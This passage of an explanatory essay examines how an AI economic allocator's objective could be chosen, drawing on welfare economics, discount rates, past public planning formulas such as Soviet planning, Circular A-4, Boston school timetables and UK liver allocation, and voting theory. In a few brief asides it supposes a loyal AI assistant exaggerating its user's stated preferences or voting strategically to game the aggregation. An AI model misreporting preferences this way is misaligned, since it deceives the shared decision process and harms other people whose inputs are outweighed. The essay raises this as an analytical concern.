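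Benanav accepts that scarcity forces trade-offs, but he thinks people seldom know in advance how much they value sustainability against comfort. He therefore wants the weights to emerge from a series of votes on actual projects. He admits that the results will be "to some extent incoherent" and considers this a virtue, because people can keep experimenting while they disagree. The two towns show the harm this incoherence can do. It may be worth accepting for a few large decisions a year, where people learn something from the argument itself.

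In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, the critic Evgeny Morozov doubts that Benanav has stopped using a single scale. Firms in Benanav's system still have to stay within budgets, so they must treat care and sustainability as costs, and in Morozov's view efficiency again becomes the overriding value. He is right that Benanav keeps one scale for costs. But a board can't choose between two projects just by knowing that each costs 20 million points, so most of Benanav's argument holds.

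A board can't vote on every price when an AI sets millions of them a day. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses a compromise in which the AI has only a partially ordered objective. Such an AI ranks one option above another when it is better on every criterion and otherwise leaves them unranked. It could then pass the unranked cases to people. This suits occasional decisions, such as whether to build a railway or a hospital, but for routine ones, such as the price of coal next Tuesday, somebody has to give the AI numerical weights for the criteria so that it can rank the options itself.

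### Adding people together

A social welfare function combines many people's welfare into one score, and its form depends on which comparisons of welfare designers think they can make. Hall and colleagues illustrate this with homes that have solar panels. On sunny days the grid can't take all their power, so the operator must turn some away. Their results, when everyone has equal weight, are as follows.

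| What the operator can compare between homes | Objective | Rule for turning power away |
|---|---|---|
| How much each home loses from a cut | Lowest total loss (the plain sum) | Waste as little power as possible |
| Only which home is worse off | Smallest loss for the worst-off home (maximin) | Make the largest cut as small as possible |
| Nothing between homes | Highest product of everyone's gains over a fallback (Nash) | Cut in a way that leaves every home selling something |

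The last row is surprising because economists could offer little advice once they refused to compare people's welfare. Hall and colleagues explain that without such comparisons, the only rules that meet the usual requirements follow one person's wishes and ignore everyone else's. The product avoids this problem by measuring each home's gain from a fallback, here the case in which the home sells no power. The assistant that triples its user's figures also gains nothing, because this triples the product for every plan and leaves the ranking unchanged.

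The best-known argument for a sum is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. He assumed that society ranks prospects in the same way. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is too. It follows that society's utility, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking, is

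W = a1 u1 + a2 u2 + ... + an un

where u1 is the first person's utility, a1 is their weight, and so on.

Harsanyi's assumptions rule out a planner who dislikes unequal outcomes, as a coin toss shows. In one prospect, heads gives two people a utility of 1 each and tails gives them both 0. In the other, the coin decides which of them gets 1 and which gets 0. Each person has an even chance of getting 1 either way, so both are indifferent, and the assumptions require society to be indifferent too. A planner who dislikes unequal outcomes would prefer the first prospect, because the two people always end up equal.

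Peter Diamond, one of several critics of Harsanyi's theorem, objected in 1967 that society shouldn't rank prospects by expected utility. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine and two equally sick patients, Ann and Bob. An equally weighted sum of their expected utilities is the same whether Ann gets the dose or a coin toss decides who gets it. Most people think the coin toss is fairer because it gives Bob a chance. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that fair treatment is part of what makes Bob's life go well and so belongs in his utility, but then Mini-Max has to measure that too.

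Sen and John Weymark objected, perhaps more damagingly, that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and nothing in the theorem shows that they also measure how well people's lives go. A cautious person and a bold one may enjoy an extra $1,000 equally but have utility functions with very different shapes. The theorem also allows one person's utility to have three times the weight of another's, so even someone who accepts every assumption still has to decide how much each person counts.

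### How much more should a gain count for the poor?

Many economists work with a family of formulas that puts much of the disagreement into one number. If x is a person's income or consumption, the isoelastic social welfare function adds up

x^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

over everyone, or ln x if η is 1. The Greek letter η, eta, is the inequality aversion. It says how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. An extra dollar for a person with income x has a weight proportional to x to the power of minus η.

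When η is 0, a dollar counts the same for everybody and the AI maximises total income. When η is 1, the formula is the sum of logarithms from the two-person example. This is the Nash form with a fallback of zero, because maximising ln x1 + ln x2 is the same as maximising x1 times x2. As η grows without limit, the formula approaches maximin, which maximises the income of the worst-off person.

In the two-person example, any η above zero leads to 50 and 50 if the weights are equal, because moving units from one person to the other loses nothing. The choice of η matters when a more equal division leaves fewer units in total. Suppose the AI can give two people 90 and 20 units, 60 and 32, or 35 and 34. The plain sum is highest for the first division, at 110. The product is highest for the second, at 1,920, against 1,800 for the first and 1,190 for the third. Maximin selects the third because its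 minimum, 34, is the highest, even though the better-off person gets 25 fewer units than in the second division and the other gets only 2 more. The isoelastic formula selects the third only when η reaches about 10.

Suppose a measure gives $100 to someone earning $80,000 and takes $20 from someone earning $20,000. The second person has a quarter of the first one's income, so each of their dollars counts 4 to the power of η times as much. In units of the richer person's dollars, the gain is always 100, while the loss is 20 when η is 0, 80 when η is 1, and about 139 when η is 1.4. The measure passes if η is below about 1.16 and fails if it is higher. That threshold is close to the official values that some governments have used.

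It may be easier to judge η by asking how much waste it would justify. Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket, because some of the money is lost along the way. If the AI takes $100 from the person earning $80,000, the transfer is worthwhile only if the person earning $20,000 receives at least $100 when η is 0, $25 when η is 1, or about $14 when η is 1.4. People who disagree about η may be disagreeing about how quickly money loses its value to someone who already has a lot, or about whether the worse off deserve priority even when the gain in welfare is the same, because the formula combines both considerations in one number.

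Hall and colleagues show that having the AI minimise a standard measure of inequality, such as the Gini index, is a mistake because it can make everyone worse off. Suppose two people would lose 1 and 2 under one plan, and 3 each under another. Minimising the Gini index, which is zero when everyone is equal, would select the second plan, although both people lose more under it.

A less obvious limitation of the isoelastic formula is that doubling everyone's income under every plan never changes the ranking of the plans, so the trade-off between total income and its distribution is the same in a famine as in a boom. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, think this is wrong. Their main example is medicine. In normal times, doctors often treat the sickest first. But New York State's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic with too few ventilators made saving the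 most lives the primary goal and gave priority to patients whom a ventilator would most likely save.

Having the AI switch from one rule to the other at a fixed level of welfare can go wrong. In a crisis it would use the plain sum and save as many people as possible. That might raise welfare enough to end the crisis, so it should have used maximin, which would lower welfare and bring the crisis back. Echenique and colleagues avoid this by making the inequality aversion rise smoothly with the welfare score and requiring the two to be consistent. In the simplest version of their formula, the score is

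v = m / (1 + m − b)

where m is the average chance of survival and b is the chance of the worst-off patient.

Suppose a hospital can give two patients survival chances of 10 and 40 per cent, or 20 per cent each. The unequal option scores about 0.217 and the equal one 0.2, so the hospital accepts the inequality. If every chance doubles, the unequal option scores about 0.385 and the equal one 0.4, so the hospital chooses equality. The same paper works out the opposite case, in which the worst off get more priority as things get worse, and mentions governments that moved education money towards vulnerable students in a crisis. Both cases are mathematically possible, so the designers still have to choose between them.

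### Parson's four numbers

Parson thinks society could come close to specifying Max's whole objective by setting four numbers: inequality aversion, a discount rate, risk aversion, and the weight of non-economic goods such as a healthy environment. He would start by weighting everyone equally, but thinks giving the worst off more weight may be permissible or even morally required in an unequal society.

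The discount rate is the rate at which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. At a rate r, a benefit t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of its size. A benefit 100 years away therefore counts for 37 per cent of its size at a rate of 1 per cent, and 5 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent. If a sea wall would prevent $100 million of damage a century from now, Max should pay up to $37 million for it at the lower rate, but only about $5 million at the higher one. The rate strongly affects how much the welfare of people living that far ahead counts, much as standing determines whose welfare counts now.

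The discount rate partly depends on inequality aversion. It usually reflects both impatience and the expectation, also found in the climate models, that future people will be richer. A common formula sets the rate at δ + ηg, where δ is the rate of pure impatience, η is inequality aversion and g is the growth rate of consumption. With no impatience and growth of 2 per cent, an η of 1 gives a rate of 2 per cent, and the benefit a century away is worth about 14 per cent of its size. An η of 1.4 gives a rate of 2.8 per cent, which reduces that to about 6 per cent. Under this formula, a legislature that raised η to help today's poor would therefore also more than halve the value of the sea wall. It could set the discount rate separately, as Parson's scheme allows, but it would then need a reason to treat a rich person in 2126 differently from a rich person today. If climate change made future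 people poorer, growth would be negative and the formula would give their gains more weight than ours. Parson also notes that the right discount function may not shrink by a constant percentage each year, in which case one number isn't enough.

Risk aversion matters when Max has to choose between a safe plan and a gamble. Suppose one plan gives everybody 50 units for certain, and another gives everybody either 100 or 10 with equal probability. The gamble has a higher average, 55, but with logarithmic utility it is only as good as a certain 32 units, so a cautious Max would choose the safe plan. However, people's own reports may already reflect their caution. If Max adds more, it may reject a gamble that everyone would have accepted. Parson accepts that society needs to make its own judgment about risk only where the individual measures don't already include one.

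The weight of non-economic goods would probably have the most influence on the size of the economy. Parson reasons that production will always use some materials and energy, and that once machines do most of the work, the environment will limit output more than any shortage of labour. A high weight would mean cleaner air and fewer goods. But this one number has to cover the air, the waterfall and everything else that people value but don't buy, so Max would need a fifth number if citizens cared more about the waterfall than about the air.

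## What has happened when public bodies wrote the objective down?

No legislature has yet set Parson's four numbers, but since the 1960s public bodies have tried to write down objectives for whole economies, school buses and donated livers. The largest of these projects never produced an agreed formula.

### The Soviet criterion of optimality

Kantorovich developed linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan when inputs and outputs rise in proportion, for a problem in the plywood industry. *In the service of plenty*, a study of his career, describes his ambition of "programming the USSR" by applying the technique to the whole country. In the 1960s, economists at a new institute in Moscow turned this ambition into a programme called the System of Optimal Functioning of the Economy. One of its manifestos, *On the Elaboration of a System of Optimal Functioning*, called for optimal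 decisions at every level, from single enterprises to Gosplan, the state planning committee. Ericson (2018) notes in slides on the programme that all of this depended critically on an "optimality criterion", the Soviet name for an objective function.

The mathematicians disagreed about what the objective should be. Kantorovich let politicians fix the proportions of final goods, then maximised the number of complete sets the economy could make. Others wanted to minimise the labour needed to carry out a given plan, or to maximise a function of consumers' welfare.

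The proportions politicians choose strongly affect the shadow prices in Kantorovich's version, even though it sounds the most modest. Suppose an economy has 120 units of steel and 120 of labour. A machine tool takes 3 units of steel and 1 of labour, and a batch of bicycles takes 1 of steel and 3 of labour. If politicians order three machine tools for every batch of bicycles, each set uses 10 units of steel and 6 of labour. The steel runs out after 12 sets, leaving 48 units of labour idle, so the shadow price of labour is zero. If they order three batches of bicycles for every machine tool, labour runs out first and the shadow price of steel is zero. Kantorovich called his shadow prices "objectively determined valuations", but they were objective only after somebody had chosen the proportions of machine tools and bicycles.

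Marxist political economists, who ran the national institutions, attacked the mathematicians on different grounds. To them, talk of consumers' utility sounded like Western economics, and they held that the aim of socialist production was already known: to satisfy the people's needs. That aim doesn't determine how many bicycles to make either. The mathematicians also disagreed with the market reformers. Fursov (2012), in *Mathematical economics in the USSR as an intellectual movement*, describes them as strong critics of the 1965 reform, which tried to bring some market measures into the command economy.

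The state honoured the mathematics with a Lenin Prize, which Kantorovich shared in 1965. But Gosplan, which was on strained terms with the institute, never used an optimality criterion to run the national plan. It kept bargaining with ministries over physical targets. The leadership probably had little reason to want such a criterion, since a formula would have shown how many bicycles it was giving up for each tank. Orekhovsky (2021) offers a hypothesis about why the state kept administrative control over prices until 1991. He suggests that both the political economists and the mathematicians were confident that scholars could discover an objective pattern of prices based on value. If he is right, the mathematicians helped to obscure their own finding that prices depend on a choice of aims.

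Western economists who wanted to measure Soviet growth had to work out the leadership's aims for themselves. Abram Bergson, the American who had introduced the social welfare function in 1938, used the phrase "planners' preferences" for the ends the leadership pursued regardless of what consumers wanted. Consumers lost out and had no way to object. By his estimates, household consumption fell from about four-fifths of national product in 1928 to little more than half in 1937, while investment and defence grew.

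The idea works like Negishi's proof in reverse, with an observer inferring the weights from what the planners did. It has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the planners got what they wanted. If a ministry orders too much steel by mistake, the observer may conclude that the planners gave steel a high weight.

### Frisch's interviews

In a lecture at Lindau, Ragnar Frisch, a Norwegian who shared the first Nobel prize in economics in 1969, urged politicians and econometricians to work together to formalise "the preference function" that any idea of an optimal policy presupposes. He insisted that politicians supply the goals and that economists keep their own out of it.

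He planned to learn the goals through interviews. Suppose a minister says that one extra point of unemployment is as bad as two extra points of inflation. The analyst writes the objective as −2u − p, where u is unemployment and p is inflation, both in per cent. Suppose also that, according to the economic model, two policies are feasible. The first gives 3 per cent unemployment and 6 per cent inflation, and the second gives 5 per cent unemployment and 3 per cent inflation. They score −12 and −13, so the minister should choose the first. If the minister thought a point of each was equally bad, the scores would be −9 and −8, and the minister should choose the second.

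According to the discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Frisch thought the analyst should ask the minister only for the gross, or "Santa Claus", form of the function, which describes what she would prefer if she could have anything. If she considers the economy's limits, she will mix her guesses about them into her answers. The analyst's model already contains those limits, probably in a better form, so they would be counted twice.

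The method is sound within its limits, and a finance ministry could already use it on Parson's four numbers. But Norwegian governments, which used large planning models for decades, never gave one an official preference function. Frisch's minister has good reasons not to state her preferences. From her answers, the unemployed would learn exactly how much inflation she would accept to reduce unemployment, and her coalition partners would learn where she would give way. Once she knows that a computer will act on her answers, she also has a reason to exaggerate, as a loyal Mini-Max does for its user.

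### Income weights in Washington and London

Government economists have had more success with a smaller task, deciding how much a dollar should count when a new regulation helps some people and costs others. In the United States, the rules are in Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office. Under the 2003 version, agencies are supposed to add up costs and benefits in plain dollars and describe separately who gets them.

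The Biden administration's version, which OMB issued on 9 November 2023 after a public comment period, let agencies weight dollars by income, using the isoelastic weights from the previous section with an inequality aversion of 1.4. The British Treasury's Green Book, the guide to appraising public spending, has offered similar weights for two decades, and its 2022 edition set inequality aversion at 1.3. If a dollar or pound counts as 1 at the median income, the weights are as follows.

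| Recipient's income | Circular A-4, 2003 | Circular A-4, 2023 | Green Book, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 1 | 2.64 | 2.46 |
| The median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 1 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

These weights can decide whether a measure goes ahead. The earlier example, which gave $100 to someone on $80,000 and took $20 from someone on $20,000, passes in unweighted dollars but fails under both sets of weights.

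Economists had practical objections as well as political ones. An agency can estimate what a rule on truck engines costs manufacturers, but it needs much more data to estimate how much of that cost falls on drivers, shareholders and people who buy groceries, and how rich each of them is. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) discusses modelling and data problems of this kind. American agencies use a single dollar value for reducing the risk of death, whatever a person's income. They have to decide whether to apply the income weight to that value too, which would make saving a poor person's life count for more than saving a rich person's.

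Few agencies had time to test the revised Circular A-4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. It was in force for about eleven months for proposed rules and about one month for the other final rules. President Trump's Executive Order 14192, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", had ordered the return to the 2003 text. He also revoked the Biden order that had started the revision, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. In April 2025 the budget director, Russell Vought, replaced the companion circular on federal programmes with a version dated October 1992 (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, Vought 2025).

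The discount rate also went back, from the 2 per cent set in the 2023 circular to the 3 and 7 per cent used in the 2003 one. A benefit 30 years away counts for 55 per cent of its value at a rate of 2 per cent, but 13 per cent at 7. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency removed the link to the 2 per cent guidance from one of its analysis tools. One signature therefore changed how much both poor people and future people count in federal analysis. Congress didn't vote on either change, or on the 2023 circular.

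The British weights have lasted much longer, through governments of both main parties. One reason may be that they have seldom mattered, since the Green Book lets departments use them but departments have mostly left them out. UK government research on weighting the benefits of transport projects illustrates the work involved, with chapters on how to define income, whether to correct for regional price differences, and what it calls the secondary market problem. If a faster train mainly raises rents near the station, for example, landlords collect a benefit that the appraisal had credited to their tenants.

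The Treasury is also inconsistent about inequality, using an aversion of 1 when it compares people across time and 1.3 when it compares people alive today. Its discount rate for the first 30 years is 3.5 per cent. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* attributes 0.5 percentage points of this to impatience and 1.0 to the risk of catastrophe. The other 2 points are expected growth of 2 per cent multiplied by the inequality aversion of 1. A pound for someone twice as rich as you counts half as much as yours if that person lives in the future, but 41 per cent as much if they live today. If the Treasury used 1.3 for both, the discount rate would be 4.1 per cent, and a benefit 30 years away would be valued at 30 per cent of its size instead of 36. There may be reasons for using two different numbers, but an AI allocator that applied both to millions of prices would need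 to be given those reasons.

In 2026, American regulators are again measuring costs and benefits in unweighted dollars, and Britain has a new edition of its guide. Webster (2026), in *The Green Book 2026*, traces the new edition to a review that the Chancellor announced in January 2025.

### Boston's school timetable

Income weights affect people through regulations they may never hear of. Parents in Boston learned how the objective affected them by looking up the time listed for their child's school.

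In 2016 Boston's public schools held a competition for a better way to plan their bus routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The team's algorithm assigns pupils to stops, joins the stops into routes and assigns buses to the routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the algorithm cut the fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017. The MIT team put the savings at $5 million a year. The 74, an education news site, reported that the algorithm did in 30 minutes what had taken ten staff 3,000 hours.

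The district then asked the MIT team to find new school start times. One bus serves several schools each morning, so the schools have to start at different times. In Boston the early starts went mostly to teenagers, and about three-quarters of high-school pupils started before 8 a.m., although doctors advise against it because adolescents fall asleep late. The team searched for start times that would keep buses cheap, let high schools begin later and stop young children from finishing late in the afternoon. The school committee, whose members the mayor appoints, approved the reform unanimously in December 2017.

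The district estimated that the plan would cut the share of high-school pupils starting before 8 a.m. from 74 per cent to 6, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33 per cent to 15. But more than four-fifths of schools would have had a new timetable, and some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 and sent children home soon after lunch. Parents protested at meetings and signed petitions. Civil-rights groups argued that the plan would be hardest on low-income parents, who can't easily change their shifts or pay for afternoon childcare. The superintendent withdrew the plan about two weeks after the vote.

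K-12 Dive reported that Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the MIT team, later told an audience that "it is hard to see the big picture" when your own children are worse off. This is a little unfair to the parents. The objective included the district's bus costs but not the burden on a cleaner who had to be home by two. Parents who complained about this gave the designers information they had lacked, much as Hayek would have expected.

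But dropping the plan also hurt people. Nobody had deliberately chosen the old timetable, and under it most teenagers kept getting up too early. They didn't crowd into meetings to protest, because people notice a loss more readily than a benefit they never receive. The withdrawal is better evidence that the plan had angry opponents than that it would have made Boston worse off.

The same team had built both systems for the district's schools. The district kept only the routing algorithm, which mostly saved money without changing anyone's daily schedule.

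### Who gets the liver

Until 2018 British hospitals received donated livers by geographical zone, and each hospital chose among its own patients, mainly by need. Since March 2018 a national scheme has used a formula, the transplant benefit score, to offer many livers to named patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme should increase the life-years gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

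Specialists chose this objective. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, set up a working unit in November 2013 and asked it to find the system with the fewest deaths on the list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later the unit recommended ranking patients by benefit:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without it

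*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how statisticians used data from the national transplant registry to build one model for each term in the subtraction, then simulated the results. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

The designers lacked long-term data, so both models count only the first five years. The decades a young patient might live after that add nothing to the result, though nobody had to decide that they were worthless. For example, an older patient might live 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 with one, while a younger patient might live 2.4 years without and 30 with. Over a lifetime, the transplant would add 11.3 years for the older patient and 27.6 for the younger. Within the first five years, it would add 4.3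 and 2.6, so the older patient goes first.

The survival times without a transplant in this example are close to real estimates. In 2024, researchers published a modelling study based on the records of 1,808 eligible patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit. Patients of 60 and over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on the standard British measure of liver disease, with a median of 56 in both groups. But the model predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. With a transplant, and counting only the first five years, the medians were 1,599 and 1,573 days. The median benefit score was therefore 1,317 for the older patients and 706 for the younger. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while still too well to qualify for the waiting list, but many younger patients had to become dangerously ill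 to score that high. The American and Eurotransplant schemes used for comparison did not prioritise by age.

The five-year limit explains only part of the older patients' lead, which comes mainly from the model's prediction that they will die sooner without a liver. The Edinburgh researchers suspect that biases in the waiting-list data distort that prediction. If it is right, though, the scheme has a serious defence, because someone with 861 days left can perhaps wait but someone with 263 can't. After the change, death rates on the list became equal across age groups, which many people would call fair. The working unit had been asked for both the fewest deaths and the longest survival, and these goals can favour different patients.

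Measured against its own objective, the scheme has had mixed results. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants didn't get worse. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, covers a longer period. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has varied from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year. The later figures don't show a lasting improvement, but because the pandemic disrupted part of that period, they don't show that the formula stopped working.

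The same review lists changes to the score that patients would hardly have noticed. For eight days in September 2019, an untested software change introduced alongside new kidney and pancreas schemes altered which patients appeared as candidates. Statisticians re-estimated the whole score in October 2022. In May 2023, officials set one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero.

Seven patient groups asked for larger changes in April 2025 in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They said that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people and that the weight of each variable was unclear. They also wanted quality of life to count. One patient who waited more than three years said, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Some liver diseases cause exhaustion or unbearable itching for years without making death imminent, and a score based on survival does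 not count relief from these symptoms.

The scheme had always made some allowance for such patients. About a tenth of the livers it offered were reserved for people with less common conditions. It also left out livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. These supplied about a quarter of transplants, and hospitals still decide who receives them. PSC Support, which represents people with a bile-duct disease that often appears in early adulthood, calls this route a lifeline because doctors could use it to help patients the formula had passed over.

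An official review committee largely agreed with the critics. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the committee's draft report in September 2025, endorses recommendations for a simpler score based on need, an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, a calculator people could use to work out priorities, and an appeals process. The charity also complains that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not reached the system. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the researchers on the Edinburgh age study.

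A similar dispute arose over hearts. British rules ranked children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and children waited five times as long as adults. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant said on 2 December 2026 it would give children much higher priority from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

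### From a timetable to an economy

Few of the people who fought these objectives rejected the stated aim. Boston's parents did not object to teenagers getting more sleep, and liver patients wanted transplants to do as much good as possible. They objected to specific choices about how to carry out the aim, such as a school's start time or how many years ahead a model counts. A small group of officials or experts had usually made those choices before most of the people affected heard about them. American income weights are a partial exception, because the two parties disagree about the aim itself.

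People objected sooner when they could easily see their own loss. Boston's parents objected within a few days. Liver patients couldn't calculate their scores, and six years passed between the start of the scheme and the study of its age effect. An AI allocator for a whole economy would be more like the liver scheme. If your rent rose by 2 per cent, the cause might be the discount rate, a higher weight on clean air or a cold winter, and you couldn't tell which without something like the calculator that the liver review recommends.

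Correcting mistakes also depended on having something outside the system to compare it with or fall back on. Boston still had its old timetable, OMB had a document from 2003, and the Edinburgh researchers could check the British score against foreign ones. If an AI had set most prices in a country for ten years, the old price lists would no longer fit the economy. Pigovian Max would be easier to reverse than the other versions, because buyers and sellers would still agree on pre-tax prices themselves.

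Small systems make the problem look harder than it is in one respect, because they can't compensate the people who lose from their decisions. A system that sets school timetables can't pay for the childcare that a new timetable makes necessary, and a transplant scheme has nothing to give the patient who comes second. An AI that controlled taxes and many different goods could give people who lost from one decision something else they valued, so fewer of its decisions would have to leave anyone badly off. Whether it did so would depend on how much weight its objective gave those people.

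The Soviet programme is the only one of these cases on the scale of an economy, and it never got its criterion. So there is no record of a country running its whole economy under a written objective, only of cities and agencies using one for a single task. Those records are good evidence about how mistakes come to light. They are much poorer evidence about whether the people in charge would then correct them, because the officials involved had little to gain from the mistakes. Boston's superintendent didn't need a 7:15 school start to keep his job, but a government might depend on the weights in an economy-wide objective to stay in power.

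## Can a vote settle the objective?

A vote can usually settle one number in the objective. Settling several at once is harder, and many other choices are never put to a vote. Parson is more optimistic, because he thinks his four numbers are simple enough for ordinary democratic methods. A legislature could write them into law and revise them periodically, parties could campaign on them, or a jury of randomly selected citizens could decide. He would even consider an expert agency working towards aims set by the legislature, if American courts allowed that much delegation.

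### One number

Suppose five voters have to set the inequality aversion, and the values they want are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3. Each voter likes a value less the further it lies from their favourite on either side, a pattern economists call single-peaked preferences. The median, 1, then beats any other value in a majority vote. The voters at 0, 0.5 and 1 would all vote against a higher value, and the voters at 1, 1.5 and 3 would all vote against a lower one. Duncan Black published the general result, the median voter theorem, in 1948.

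If officials collect the five numbers and take the median, nobody gains by lying. The voter at 3 could ask for 10, but the median would still be 1. The voter at 0.5 can move the median only by asking for more than 1, which would raise it further above 0.5. An average would be much easier to manipulate. If everyone answered honestly it would be 1.2, but the voter at 3 could raise it to 2.6 by asking for 10.

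The median is hard to shift by exaggerating because it doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. *Chapter 10*, a set of course notes on voting, points out that for the same reason, the median may not be the value that does the most good. Even if the voter at 3 is desperate and the other four barely care, the result is still 1.

The case for majority rule is even stronger when there are only two options, such as keeping the inequality aversion at 1.3 or raising it to 1.4. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only method that gives a result for any set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds to extra support, as List explains in *Social Choice Theory*. Majorities can also be good at judging facts. If three voters each have a 60 per cent chance of correctly predicting whether the economy will grow by 2 per cent, and they judge independently, the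 majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. This supports voting on the growth forecast in the discount rate. It supports voting on inequality aversion only if there is a correct value and voters are better than chance at finding it.

### Several numbers at once

Now three voters set the inequality aversion and the discount rate together. The first wants both at zero. The second wants an inequality aversion of 3 and a discount rate of zero, and the third wants an inequality aversion of zero and a discount rate of 3 per cent. Each voter scores a package by squaring the gap between the package and their ideal on each number, then adding the two squares. Lower scores are better.

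| Voter's ideal (inequality aversion, discount rate) | Package A (1, 1%) | Package B (1, 0%) | Package C (0, 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter (0, 0%) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second voter (3, 0%) | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Third voter (0, 3%) | 5 | 10 | 9 |

The first and second voters prefer B to A, and the first and third prefer C to B. But the second and third prefer A to C, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

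Black's theorem doesn't apply, because no arrangement of these three packages on a line gives every voter a single peak. On such a line, no voter would rank the middle package last, but each of these packages is some voter's last choice. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, recommends checking this as an exercise.

Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the winner. If the chair puts A against B and then the winner against C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if A faces C first, B wins.

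The chair can also lead the voters to a package they all like less than the one they started with. Package D sets the inequality aversion at 2.5 and the discount rate at 2.5 per cent, and scores 12.5 with the first voter and 6.5 with each of the others. Starting from A, one majority would vote to move to B, another to move from B to C, and a third to move from C to D. Yet all three voters prefer A to D. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when voters judge packages by distance from their ideals and have two or more numbers to set, a chair can lead them from any package to any other through a series of majority votes, unless their ideals have a rare symmetry.

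McKelvey's voters never look ahead, though, and his chair can go on proposing packages forever. Real legislatures have parties, committees and deadlines, and their budgets don't keep shifting from one package to another. The importance of cycles is also easy to exaggerate. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if people's rankings are random, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the options approaches certainty as the number of options grows. But people's rankings aren't random, and a cycle among three bad packages does no harm if a fourth package beats them all.

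### What Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some cleverer method could avoid the problem. He considered every method that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, and set five conditions:

- The method works for any combination of rankings that voters might have.
- The group ranking is always consistent, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
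- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter's strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and at least two voters, no voting method meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails only the second. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) proves the stronger result that any method meeting the other four conditions will, for some set of voters, produce a cycle that includes every option, so there isn't even a group of front-runners.

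An AI allocator's objective must meet the second condition, because an objective function's scores can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. So any method that builds the objective from voters' rankings alone must break one of the other conditions for some set of voters. Designers can choose which one, and they usually give up the fourth.

Arrow showed that no voting method works for every possible set of voters, but many methods work for some. If a country's voters all have single-peaked preferences about one number, majority voting gives them a consistent answer. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he concluded that government by the will of the people is "an incoherent illusion", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

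Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem about honest voting in the 1970s. It applies to any method that picks one winner without using chance, accepts any rankings and allows at least three options to win. If no voter can ever do better by misreporting their ranking, the method is a dictatorship, meaning it always picks the same voter's favourite among the options that can win.

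The second voter in the table could take advantage of this. Suppose the chair puts A against B first and the winner against C. If everyone votes honestly, C wins, which is her worst result. But if she votes for A in the first round, although she prefers B, A wins that round and then beats C. Most people don't bother with such calculations in an election. A loyal Mini-Max could do them for every user before every vote, so the theorem might matter more in Parson's world than in ours.

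Voters' good intentions don't automatically make a voting method safe. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) study people who act so that each person gets the best result everyone else's choices can jointly provide. They prove that if such people can have any strict ranking of the options, the only efficient rules a designer can reliably put into practice are dictatorial. When there are at least three people and they are self-interested, some efficient rules without a dictator do work. The result for altruistic voters covers only this one technical kind of altruism.

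### Ways out and what they cost

Arrow lets voters submit only rankings because he thought it meaningless to compare the strength of different people's preferences. List describes Amartya Sen's reply that a planner ranking outcomes by welfare may be entitled to more information than an election official. If the scores in the table measure real losses and the AI can add them up, the cycle disappears. The three voters' losses total 12 under package A, 15 under B, 18 under C and 25.5 under D. No possible package has a smaller total loss than A.

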